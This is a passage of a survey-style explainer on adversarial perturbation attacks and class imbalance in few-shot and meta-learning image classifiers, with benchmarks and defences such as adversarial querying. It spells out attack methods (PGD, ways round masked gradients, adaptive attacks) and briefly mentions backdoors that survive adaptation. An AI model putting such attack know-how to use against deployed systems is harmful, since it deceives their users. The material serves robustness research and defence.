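# Adversarial attacks and skewed data in few-shot, transfer and meta-learning

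## Background: learning from few examples, and two ways it can fail

Few-shot learning is the study of models that learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples. It matters wherever labels are scarce, as with photographs of a rare species or scans of an unusual disease. A large neural network trained from scratch on 25 photographs will overfit, learning their incidental details as readily as the features they share, so nearly every method reuses something from earlier training. Transfer learning pre-trains a model on one dataset and adapts it to another. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones.

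Such models can fail because an attacker alters the data, or because the data contain far more examples of some classes than of others. Ordinary machine learning has both problems too, but a model with five examples per class depends heavily on each one, and it also keeps any flaws from its earlier training.

### A few-shot task

Suppose a model must tell apart house finches, robins, meerkats, ferrets and catamarans, and has five labelled photographs of each. This is a 5-way 5-shot task in the usual "n-way k-shot" notation, which *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) sets out. The 25 labelled photographs form the support set, and the photographs the model must then classify form the query set. The query set commonly has 15 photographs per class, or 75 in total, none of which are in the support set.

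Much of the research draws such tasks from miniImageNet, a dataset that *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 84 × 84 pixels, with 600 in each of 100 classes. A standard split uses 64 classes for meta-training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for meta-testing, which measures how well the model learns new classes. The finch-to-catamaran task counts as a test only if its five classes are not among the 64 used for meta-training.

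Galan-Cuenca and colleagues think this is still too generous. The classes differ between the phases, but the photographs come from the same collection and look alike, so the model has in effect trained on many labelled images from the domain where labels are supposed to be scarce. A hospital with five scans of a rare disease may not have a large set of labelled scans of related diseases. Their objection concerns accuracy, but it applies equally to robustness scores measured on the same benchmarks.

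### The two loops of meta-training

Meta-training uses small learning problems, called episodes, that imitate the test. For each episode, the training program picks five of the 64 classes at random and draws five support photographs and a few queries from each. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) used six queries per class during meta-training and ran 60 rounds of 1,000 episodes.

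Within an episode, the inner loop adapts the model to the 25 support photographs. The adapted model then classifies the queries, and the outer loop uses its errors to adjust the parameters that all episodes share. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) use "base learner" for the part that adapts within an episode and "meta-learner" for the part that improves across episodes. The inner loop has to be simple because the outer loop must differentiate through it, which means calculating how a small change in the shared parameters would change the adapted model and therefore its error on the queries.

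Meta-training uses the query labels to compute the loss that the model learns from, while meta-testing uses them only to score the model's predictions.

### Four learners

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) examined the four meta-learners that recur in work on robustness. These meta-learners differ mainly in how much of the network they change for a new task. The network can be split into a backbone, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and a head, the final layer, which turns features into a class.

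**MAML** changes everything. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, let the inner loop run ordinary gradient descent on all the weights θ, using the loss L on the support set S:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; S)

Here α is the step size, and the model may take one such step or several. The outer loop then moves the starting point θ so that the adapted weights θ′ do well on the query sets Q of a batch of episodes:

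θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′; Q)

The second gradient is taken with respect to θ, while the loss depends on θ′, so the calculation contains a gradient of a gradient. This takes extra memory and time, and some versions of the method drop the second-order part. For the example task, MAML starts from weights that suit no particular animal and takes a few gradient steps on the 25 photographs. The result is a five-class classifier in which every layer has changed slightly.

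**ProtoNet**, short for prototypical networks, changes no weights at all. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, pass the five finch photographs through the backbone f, average the five feature vectors, and call the average the finch prototype c. They do the same for the other four classes. A query x goes to the nearest prototype, with probabilities that fall off with squared distance:

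p(class k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

Expanding the square shows that this rule is a linear classifier on the features, with weights 2cₖ and offset −‖cₖ‖² for each class, so all of its flexibility comes from the backbone. Because each prototype is the average of five support photographs, a shift in one photograph's features moves the prototype by a fifth of that shift.

**R2-D2**, the method of Bertinetto and colleagues, keeps the backbone fixed within an episode and fits a new last layer by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Stack the 25 feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and the labels as the rows of Y, with a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere. The new layer W then has an exact formula:

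W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The outer loop can learn the penalty λ. As written, the formula inverts a matrix with one row per feature, or 1,600 rows for the backbone that Snell and colleagues used for miniImageNet. An algebraic identity turns it into Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y, where the matrix to invert has one row per example and is only 25 × 25. Regression outputs are not class probabilities, so the method rescales them with a learned scale and offset before it computes the query loss.

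**MetaOptNet**, from Lee and colleagues, also replaces only the last layer, but fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes. It chooses a weight vector wₖ for each class to minimise

½ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² + C Σₙ ξₙ

under the condition that, for each support photograph n, the right class scores at least 1 − ξₙ higher than every other class. The slack ξₙ lets a photograph miss the margin at a price C. No formula gives the answer directly. The problem is convex, though, with a single optimum, and the outer loop can differentiate the conditions that hold at that optimum without retracing the solver's steps. In its dual form the problem has one variable per photograph and class, 125 for the example task, however many features the backbone produces.

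ProtoNet is quick but depends entirely on the quality of its feature space, and its finch prototype does not depend on where the robins lie in that space. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet fit boundaries between classes, so the 20 photographs of other classes help determine where the finch class ends. MAML can change the features themselves, but this gives it the most awkward outer loop.

### Transfer learning and learning from a prompt

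Transfer learning does not use episodes. One might train a network on all 64 classes at once, replace its head with a new one with five outputs, and train on the 25 photographs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, distinguish full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, from linear probing, which trains the head and freezes the backbone. Mechanically, full fine-tuning is close to MAML's inner loop, and linear probing is close to R2-D2's. But transfer learning has no outer loop to tune the starting point for the adaptation that follows.

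The choice between the two can affect accuracy as well as speed. For a simplified two-layer linear network, Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training examples span. Features in other directions stay the same while the head adjusts to the changed ones, so the network can do worse on inputs unlike the training examples. Their remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network, because the backbone changes less when the head already fits.

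In-context learning goes further than any of these methods because it updates none of the model's weights. The model receives the labelled examples, which serve as the support set, followed by the query, and then answers. A model that accepts images could receive the 25 photographs with their names, then a 26th without a name. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, describes this process as the inner loop of meta-learning and pre-training as the outer loop.

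Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, make the parallel exact in a small case. They study a stripped-down transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks with two classes labelled +1 and −1. After N examples it classifies a new input x by the sign of

((1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀ W x

where training over many earlier tasks has fixed the matrix W. If the two classes have equal numbers of examples, the term in brackets is half the difference between the class averages, which makes the method a near relative of ProtoNet. Magen and Vardi also prove what the earlier tasks are worth. When the classes differ only within a k-dimensional part of a d-dimensional input space, and this part is the same for every task, the trained transformer needs a number of examples that grows with k (up to logarithmic factors). A learner that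 sees only the new task needs a number that grows with d. The saving depends on the new task really sharing that structure.

### Perturbed inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of two panda pictures that look identical to a person, though the network classifies only one correctly. In the running example, an attacker adjusts a query photograph of a ferret until the adapted model labels it a meerkat.

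The perturbation budget ε limits how large the change to an image can be. Under the most common rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. A change of that size is hard to notice, but the attacker can change all 21,168 values in an 84 × 84 colour image at once.

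The standard way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the model's loss on the true label y. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every value by η in that direction, and applies the projection Π, which brings any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image and repeats the step. Goldblum and colleagues used η = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, so four steps in a constant direction move a pixel from its original value to the limit. Against a few-shot learner, the attacker computes the gradient on the model after it has adapted to the support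 set.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the maximum by finding the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on a given input. Training solves the minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average (E) over the data. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum, and gradient descent then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. With n attack steps, each update takes about n + 1 times the usual gradient computation. A meta-learner can apply the same objective to the queries of each training episode, as Goldblum and colleagues do in their adversarial querying method.

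If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. PGD cannot prove this, because it finds a local maximum of the loss and a higher one may exist. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. Accuracy under PGD is therefore best read as an upper bound on a model's true robustness.

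### Uneven classes

Class imbalance needs no attacker. Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance*, measure it by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest:

ρ = K_max / K_min

The balanced example task has ρ = 1. Now keep the total at 25 photographs but let there be one finch, three robins, five meerkats, seven ferrets and nine catamarans. The ratio is 9. (It would also be 9 with one finch and nine of everything else, so ρ does not capture the whole shape of the imbalance.)

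This affects the four learners in different places. ProtoNet's finch prototype now comes from a single photograph, including its odd lighting and background, while the catamaran prototype averages nine. In R2-D2's regression, finches contribute one of the 25 error terms and catamarans nine, so the fit favours catamarans. The same is true of the loss that MAML reduces, unless someone reweights it.

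### Where a fault can enter

Xue, An and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Toward Few-Shot Learning in the Open World*, that standard few-shot research assumes clean, complete and fixed data. In practice, the support set or the larger dataset behind it can contain wrong labels, and the two can come from different distributions. The table sorts such faults by where they enter and by whether an attacker or uneven data causes them. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker can use to make the model err.

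| Point of entry | An attacker | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Poisons examples, or plants a backdoor that survives adaptation | A few classes have many examples and many classes have few |
| Meta-training tasks | Corrupts images or labels in the training episodes | Class sizes differ within episodes, or in the dataset that supplies them |
| Support set (or prompt) | Perturbs or mislabels some of the 25 examples | One finch, nine catamarans |
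| Query | Perturbs the input within the budget ε | Classes turn up in use at different rates than in training |

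## How vulnerability to perturbed test inputs is measured, and what ordinary few-shot learners score

Researchers measure a model's vulnerability to perturbed queries by comparing its clean accuracy with its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of queries the model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Few-shot learners trained in the ordinary way usually have robust accuracy close to zero on photographs.

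### Why small changes are enough

Take a score that is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. Within a budget of ε, the attacker does best by moving each value the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of w·δ = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

If a model's score is a weighted sum of the 21,168 values in an 84 × 84 colour image, and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the score by about 6.6. Each value contributes only 0.0003 of that. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of ferret against meerkat, this multiplies the odds by more than 700. Random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only about 0.05, because its contributions mostly cancel, so a model can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail under attack.

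Within such a small perturbation budget, a deep network is often close enough to linear that its gradient can take the place of w. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step to account for the remaining nonlinearity. Besides local linearity, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists reliance on fragile features and poor generalisation beyond the training distribution as explanations for adversarial vulnerability, and attributes part of it to the final layer.

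### The benchmark of undefended learners

In the 2020 version of their paper, Goldblum and colleagues trained the four meta-learners without any defence and attacked their queries. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and each score rests on 150,000 test samples. The support photographs stayed clean. These are the results on miniImageNet:

| Learner | Clean, 1-shot | Clean, 5-shot | Robust, 1-shot | Robust, 5-shot |
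|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 43.26% | 70.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2 | 55.22% | 73.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.65% | 78.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MAML | 45.04% | 60.25% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The attacked models do far worse than random guessing, which would score 20% on a 5-way task. Going from one example per class to five raised clean accuracy by 15 to 27 points but did not raise robust accuracy. The three learners other than MAML also had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of smaller images, where their 5-shot clean accuracy was 80 to 84%.

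MetaOptNet's score of zero is the most informative because its support vector machine seeks a wide margin between classes. That margin is in feature space, though, and the backbone determines how far a small change in pixels moves the features. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a robust method of fitting the head cannot make up for an ordinary backbone.

The attacker does not need access to the model. Perturbations that Goldblum and colleagues computed on a different network also reduced the accuracy of undefended R2-D2 to 0.00% on CIFAR-FS.

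### Cheap remedies that failed

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would be convenient to use it only when a model adapts to a new task. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with MAML. They meta-trained it normally, then perturbed the support images with seven-step PGD during adaptation. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. With one example per class, robust accuracy reached only 0.20%. Ten gradient steps on 25 images are probably too few to replace the features learned in meta-training.

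They also tried denoising layers, which smooth the feature maps inside a network and had worked well in very large ImageNet models. They added these layers to an R2-D2 model that had already undergone adversarial meta-training. Even with the best placement, robust accuracy fell from 31.52% to 31.14%, so the layers added no robustness beyond what adversarial training had given this small network.

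Another approach is to clean the image before the model receives it. DefenseGAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, to try to remove the perturbation. The super-resolution defence filters the image and then rebuilds its detail with a second network. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, an R2-D2 model trained without adversarial examples reached 28.05% robust accuracy with DefenseGAN and 23.00% with super-resolution. Both defences cut its clean accuracy from 82.81% to 35.15%. An adversarially meta-trained R2-D2 did much better on both measures, with 69.25% clean and 44.80% robust accuracy.

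The comparison even favoured the cleaning methods, because Goldblum and colleagues trained the generator and the super-resolution network on all the classes of CIFAR-100, the dataset behind CIFAR-FS, including those in the test tasks. Someone with only five photographs of a new class would not have that training data.

### Why Omniglot looked safer

On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, undefended MAML had 82.28% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks and 68.46% on 1-shot tasks. Adversarial training at adaptation raised these figures to 87.94% and 74.66%. Goldblum and colleagues say only that Omniglot is an easier dataset, but the arithmetic above may explain why.

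Researchers usually shrink Omniglot images to 28 × 28 pixels with one grey value each, which gives 784 values. With weights of ±0.01, the same budget of 8/255 moves a linear score by 0.25 instead of 6.6. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a model with fewer inputs may give each a larger weight. The characters are also dark strokes on a light background, and a shift of 8/255 barely changes that contrast. Mądry and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits, almost ten times as much. Omniglot's high scores therefore come from a mild attack on simple images, and are little evidence that the same model would withstand attacks on photographs.

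### What makes a robust score trustworthy

A score of zero is easy to verify, because anyone can feed the perturbed images to the model. A high score shows only that one attack failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

**Strength and budget.** The weakest common test is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient's sign. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Learning*, one of the early papers on few-shot defences, relied mainly on FGSM because it is fast, with PGD as a supplementary test. The difference can be large. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, attacked a few-shot version of CLIP,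 a model that matches images to text. FGSM with a budget of 10 left 14.56% accuracy on ImageNet, while 20-step PGD with a budget of only 2 left 5.51%. (The paper gives no unit for the budget; the usual one is 1/255.)

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that robust accuracy depends heavily on how the evaluator configures the attack, so a figure is hard to interpret without the attack's budget, step count and step size. Robust accuracy is also an average at a single budget, so some later work reports expected robustness, which covers a range of budgets, or balanced robustness, which weights each class equally.

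**Gradient masking.** Sometimes an attack fails because the model offers no useful gradient to follow, even though damaging perturbations exist. Athalye and colleagues traced deliberate or built-in cases to operations without a correct gradient, to randomness at test time, and to computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
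- An attack without access to the model's internals does more damage than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still leaves some accuracy.
- Random sampling finds damaging perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

An attacker with an unlimited budget could turn the ferret photograph into a photograph of a meerkat, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on machine-learning models for elections, reports a network that kept 16% accuracy when the budget covered the entire range of pixel values. The attack was failing, so the accuracy measured at smaller budgets was unreliable too.

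An attacker can get around masked gradients. If one operation has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real model forwards and use a smooth approximation of that operation when calculating the gradient backwards. If the model behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods on nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

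DefenseGAN was the one defense that partly withstood attack, keeping 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues found that the principle behind it gives 0% accuracy, but that imperfections in practice stopped the ideal attack from working. The 28.05% that DefenseGAN scored in the few-shot benchmark may therefore overstate its robustness.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and warned that a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

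An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test. By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with one, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Most were close to plain gradient descent through the whole defence, with a loss function that rose as the model came closer to an error.

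Tramèr and colleagues also found that when designers combined their defences with adversarial training, the result was often less robust than adversarial training alone. A model trained against weak attacks learns to resist only weak attacks. The researchers concluded that no automatic procedure can replace carefully tuning the attack to each defence.

**AutoAttack.** An automatic procedure can still set a minimum standard. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a defender cannot get a better score by tuning them badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) sets out the four:

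- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
- A second Auto-PGD attack pushes the image towards chosen wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of differences between class scores, which keeps the gradient useful when the model is very confident.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

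Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), in all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the defence's original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. However, the paper's own comparison of AutoAttack with FGSM and PGD led to the same overall conclusions in nearly every configuration. Researchers are still looking for reliable tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes later work that found gradient masking in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, under certain settings. It also reviews work that found inflated scores for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, which generates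 images by removing noise.

Few-shot papers usually average accuracy over T randomly drawn tasks and report a 95% interval of ±1.96 σ/√T, where σ is the spread of accuracy across tasks. The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but they often reuse the same images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this reuse with 600 tasks from a texture dataset that has 840 test images. Each task needs 100 images, so the average image appears about 71 times. For one classifier on CLIP features, the usual interval was ±0.52 points, compared with ±4.50 when no image could appear twice.

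The narrow interval describes what would happen if someone dealt the same images into new tasks. The wide one allows for new images, which is normally what a reader wants to know. Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing both methods on the same tasks and analysing the difference between their accuracies A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for another, so the two methods' scores are positively correlated, and their difference varies less than it would if the scores were independent.

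The few-shot robustness benchmark has the same problem. Goldblum and colleagues put their standard error below 0.13 points by treating 150,000 test samples as independent, but the 20 test classes of miniImageNet contain only 12,000 photographs, so the samples must reuse photographs. This hardly matters for a score of 0.00%, but it does when two defences are a point apart. Random variation between training runs also matters in such close comparisons. Li and colleagues found that results could change with the initial weights, the order of the data and random behaviour in the graphics-card software, and fixed all of these before comparing methods.

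### Undefended learners with modern backbones

The older benchmark used small networks that saw only 64 classes in meta-training. Pre-training on far more images has raised clean accuracy, but measurements from 2025 show much the same weakness. Ghiasvand and colleagues found that CLIP with 16 examples per class scored 73.41% on clean ImageNet images and 5.51% under PGD. With one example per class, it scored 70.24% and 4.73%. Accuracy under attack also varied by dataset, with 31.05% on a collection of common objects and 2.45% on photographs of food. All of these scores are above zero, but the perturbation budget was only a quarter of the older benchmark's, if it was given in units of 1/255.

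Factory inspection is a different kind of few-shot task, in which a detector receives a few reference pictures of intact products and must find defects in new pictures. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) builds such a detector on DINOv2, a large vision model pre-trained without labels, and keeps the model's weights frozen. The detector cuts each picture into patches and measures how far each patch's features are from those of the nearest reference patch. A large distance suggests a defect.

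This design is hard to attack because the nearest patch can change abruptly as the image changes, which makes the gradient too noisy to follow. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and ran 20-step PGD through it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured the chance that a defective product gets a higher anomaly score than an intact one, for which guessing gives 50%. With four reference pictures, the attack cut this chance from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD, a standard inspection dataset. Eight reference pictures did not help, with 23.5% under attack.

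AutoAttack requires a classifier with a score for each class, so it does not fit this detector directly. To test their own defence, Khan and Krawczyk wrote an adaptive attack, which lowered the defence's score on MVTec-AD to 67.1%, from 76.2% under PGD. On a second dataset, however, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than PGD, with a score of 62.5% compared with 61.8% under PGD. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the adaptive attack was probably not the strongest possible, and the defence's true scores may be lower.

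The weakness lies in DINOv2 itself and is not specific to this detector. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls the model "extremely vulnerable" even to attacks that ignore the task and push an image's features as far as possible from their original values. An attacker could prepare such an image without knowing which few-shot task it will be used in. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that the small version of DINOv2 performs well under blur, compression and loss of colour but very poorly under plain PGD, much as the arithmetic of random versus deliberately chosen changes would suggest. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model at high noise levels reduced performance on every task and for every model size tested, a drawback also seen with DefenseGAN.

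A recent result by Wang seems to conflict with ProtoNet's score of zero. An ordinary image classifier trained with a head that picks the nearest class centre, as ProtoNet does, kept high accuracy under very small perturbations, while the accuracy of the same network with a linear head collapsed. But ProtoNet's rule is also a linear classifier on the features, so the distance rule alone cannot explain the difference. The features a network learns when trained with such a head may explain more. Wang's test also used ten classes with thousands of training images each, whereas ProtoNet was tested on unseen classes with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

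Wang's attempt to build on the idea suffered from gradient masking. A version that derived its class centres from the linear head's predictions looked robust, but perturbations aimed at the linear head defeated it. Wang added fixed centres from the whole dataset and devised a stricter test. The test attacks the linear head and a smoothed copy of the defence, runs Square Attack on the real model, and takes the lowest resulting accuracy as the score.

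## Adversarial training during meta-training

Adapting to 25 support images cannot make a fragile backbone robust, but meta-training can draw on far more data, such as the 38,400 images in miniImageNet's 64 training classes. Several methods therefore perturb images in the training episodes. They differ in which images they perturb (support, query or both) and in how much weight they give clean ones.

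### ADML and its weak test

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, brought perturbed images into both loops of MAML. Their method, ADML, makes a perturbed copy of every support image and every query in an episode. The inner loop then moves the shared weights θ in two separate directions:

θ_clean = θ − α ∇L(θ; S_clean)

θ_adv = θ − α ∇L(θ; S_adv)

The outer loop evaluates θ_clean on perturbed queries and θ_adv on clean queries, then adjusts θ to reduce both losses. The aim is to find a starting point from which a model adapted to one kind of image also performs well on the other.

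The first results looked excellent. On 5-shot miniImageNet, ADML's accuracy was 59.38% on clean queries and 57.03% on attacked ones. Under attack, plain MAML fell from 61.45% to 36.65%, and a simpler variant that mixed clean and perturbed images in both loops fell from 57.13% to 41.65%.

But the attack was one-step FGSM with a budget of 2 (presumably in units of 1/255), which is mild, since the undefended model kept 36.65% accuracy. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Duan, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports that undefended MAML's accuracy fell to 7.36% under FGSM and 1.72% under 10-step PGD at the same nominal budget.

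ADML's own scores are another warning sign. On 5-shot CIFAR-100 tasks, its accuracy was 65.68% at a budget of 2 but only 59.15% at a budget of 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget can always choose the smaller change, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The model had been trained on one-step perturbations of size 2 and had probably learned to recognise their pattern, which depends on the true label.

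Goldblum and colleagues re-implemented ADML and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. On 5-shot miniImageNet, its clean accuracy was 47.75%, but its robust accuracy was 18.49%, slightly worse than random guessing.

### Adversarial querying, step by step

Goldblum and colleagues' own method, adversarial querying, perturbs only the queries. Each episode has four steps:

1. Sample a task, with a support set S and some queries.
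2. Adapt the model to the clean support set, using whatever inner loop the learner normally has.
3. Hold the adapted model fixed and perturb each query to raise its loss.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed queries and update the shared parameters θ, differentiating through the adaptation in step 2.

If A(θ, S) stands for the parameters after adaptation, the objective is

min over θ of E₍S,(x,y)₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(A(θ, S); x + δ, y) ]

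This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with A(θ, S) in place of θ. Attacks during training therefore target the same kind of model that an attacker would face after deployment, one that has just adapted to a new task.

For R2-D2, step 2 fits a ridge-regression head to the 25 clean photographs. Step 3 might change a ferret query until that head classifies it as a meerkat. In step 4, the backbone affects the loss through both the query's features and the support features used to fit the head, and the gradient covers both routes. Training thus searches for features that let a head fitted to clean photographs, five of them of ferrets, correctly classify a perturbed ferret.

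The slowdown was smaller than the usual factor of n + 1 for n attack steps. On four graphics cards, an epoch took 1.4 times as long for ProtoNet, 2.7 times for R2-D2 and 4.7 times for MetaOptNet. Training for the full 60 epochs went from about 4 hours to 11 for R2-D2, and from about 20 to 93 for MetaOptNet. Adapting the finished model to a new task takes no extra computation, because the support images stay clean.

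### What adversarial querying achieved

These are the 2020 results on miniImageNet, under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Learner | Clean, 1-shot | Robust, 1-shot | Clean, 5-shot | Robust, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 33.31% | 17.69% | 52.04% | 27.99% |
| R2-D2 | 37.91% | 20.59% | 57.87% | 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet | 43.74% | 18.37% | 60.71% | 28.08% |
| MAML | 21.42% | 17.90% | 33.45% | 23.07% |

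Without adversarial querying, R2-D2 had 73.02% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks. Adversarial querying raised robust accuracy by 31.52 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points.

The 1-shot column is much less impressive than it looks beside a baseline of zero. A classifier that ignores the photograph and always answers "ferret" gets 20% on a 5-way task, and no perturbation can change its answer. Only R2-D2 beat that figure, by 0.59 points. (On the easier CIFAR-FS, the three learners other than MAML did better, with 26 to 32% robust accuracy from one example per class.)

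Goldblum and colleagues' claim that adversarial querying beats ADML on both clean and robust accuracy holds for R2-D2 but not for MAML, the learner ADML is based on. MAML with adversarial querying had 23.07% robust accuracy, 4.6 points above ADML's 18.49%, but its clean accuracy was 33.45%, 14.3 points below ADML's 47.75%. Duan and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction with their milder attack.

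The robust scores have held up fairly well under further attacks. Restarting PGD from 20 random points lowered R2-D2's 5-shot score only from 31.52% to 30.31%. On CIFAR-FS, R2-D2 scored 59.68% against perturbations computed on a different network and 44.80% under direct attack, and direct attacks are expected to be the stronger of the two when gradients are not masked. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation of Similarity and Class Concept*, later ran AutoAttack on adversarial querying with a four-layer backbone. Robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet was 24.68%, compared with 28.16% under PGD.

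The choice of head matters more with adversarial training than without it. When Goldblum and colleagues gave MetaOptNet the same backbone as R2-D2, the two undefended learners had almost identical clean accuracy (73.15% and 73.02%). After adversarial querying, robust accuracy was 24.68% for MetaOptNet, 28.39% for ProtoNet and 31.52% for R2-D2. R2-D2's ridge regression head seems to suit adversarial querying better than MetaOptNet's support vector machine, but the reason is unclear.

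### Does the inner loop need attacks too?

In use, the model adapts to clean support photographs and then classifies perturbed queries, and the training loss on perturbed queries measures its performance in this setting. Attacking only the support images would instead train the model for accuracy on clean queries after adapting to perturbed images. Attacking both doubles the number of attacks and trains the starting point for adaptation to perturbed images, so the user would also have to perturb the support images when adapting the model.

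The experiments support this. For MAML on 5-shot miniImageNet, perturbing the support images as well as the queries gave 29.98% clean and 22.55% robust accuracy, slightly worse than perturbing the queries alone. On 5-shot Omniglot, the handwritten-character benchmark, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 95.85% to 77.73%. Robust accuracy recovered to 95.65% only when the researchers also perturbed the support images at meta-testing.

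Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, studied the question more systematically. Their framework, R-MAML, adds a loss R on perturbed images to either loop:

inner loop: L(θ; S) + γ_in R(θ; S)

outer loop: L(θ′; Q) + γ_out R(θ′; Q)

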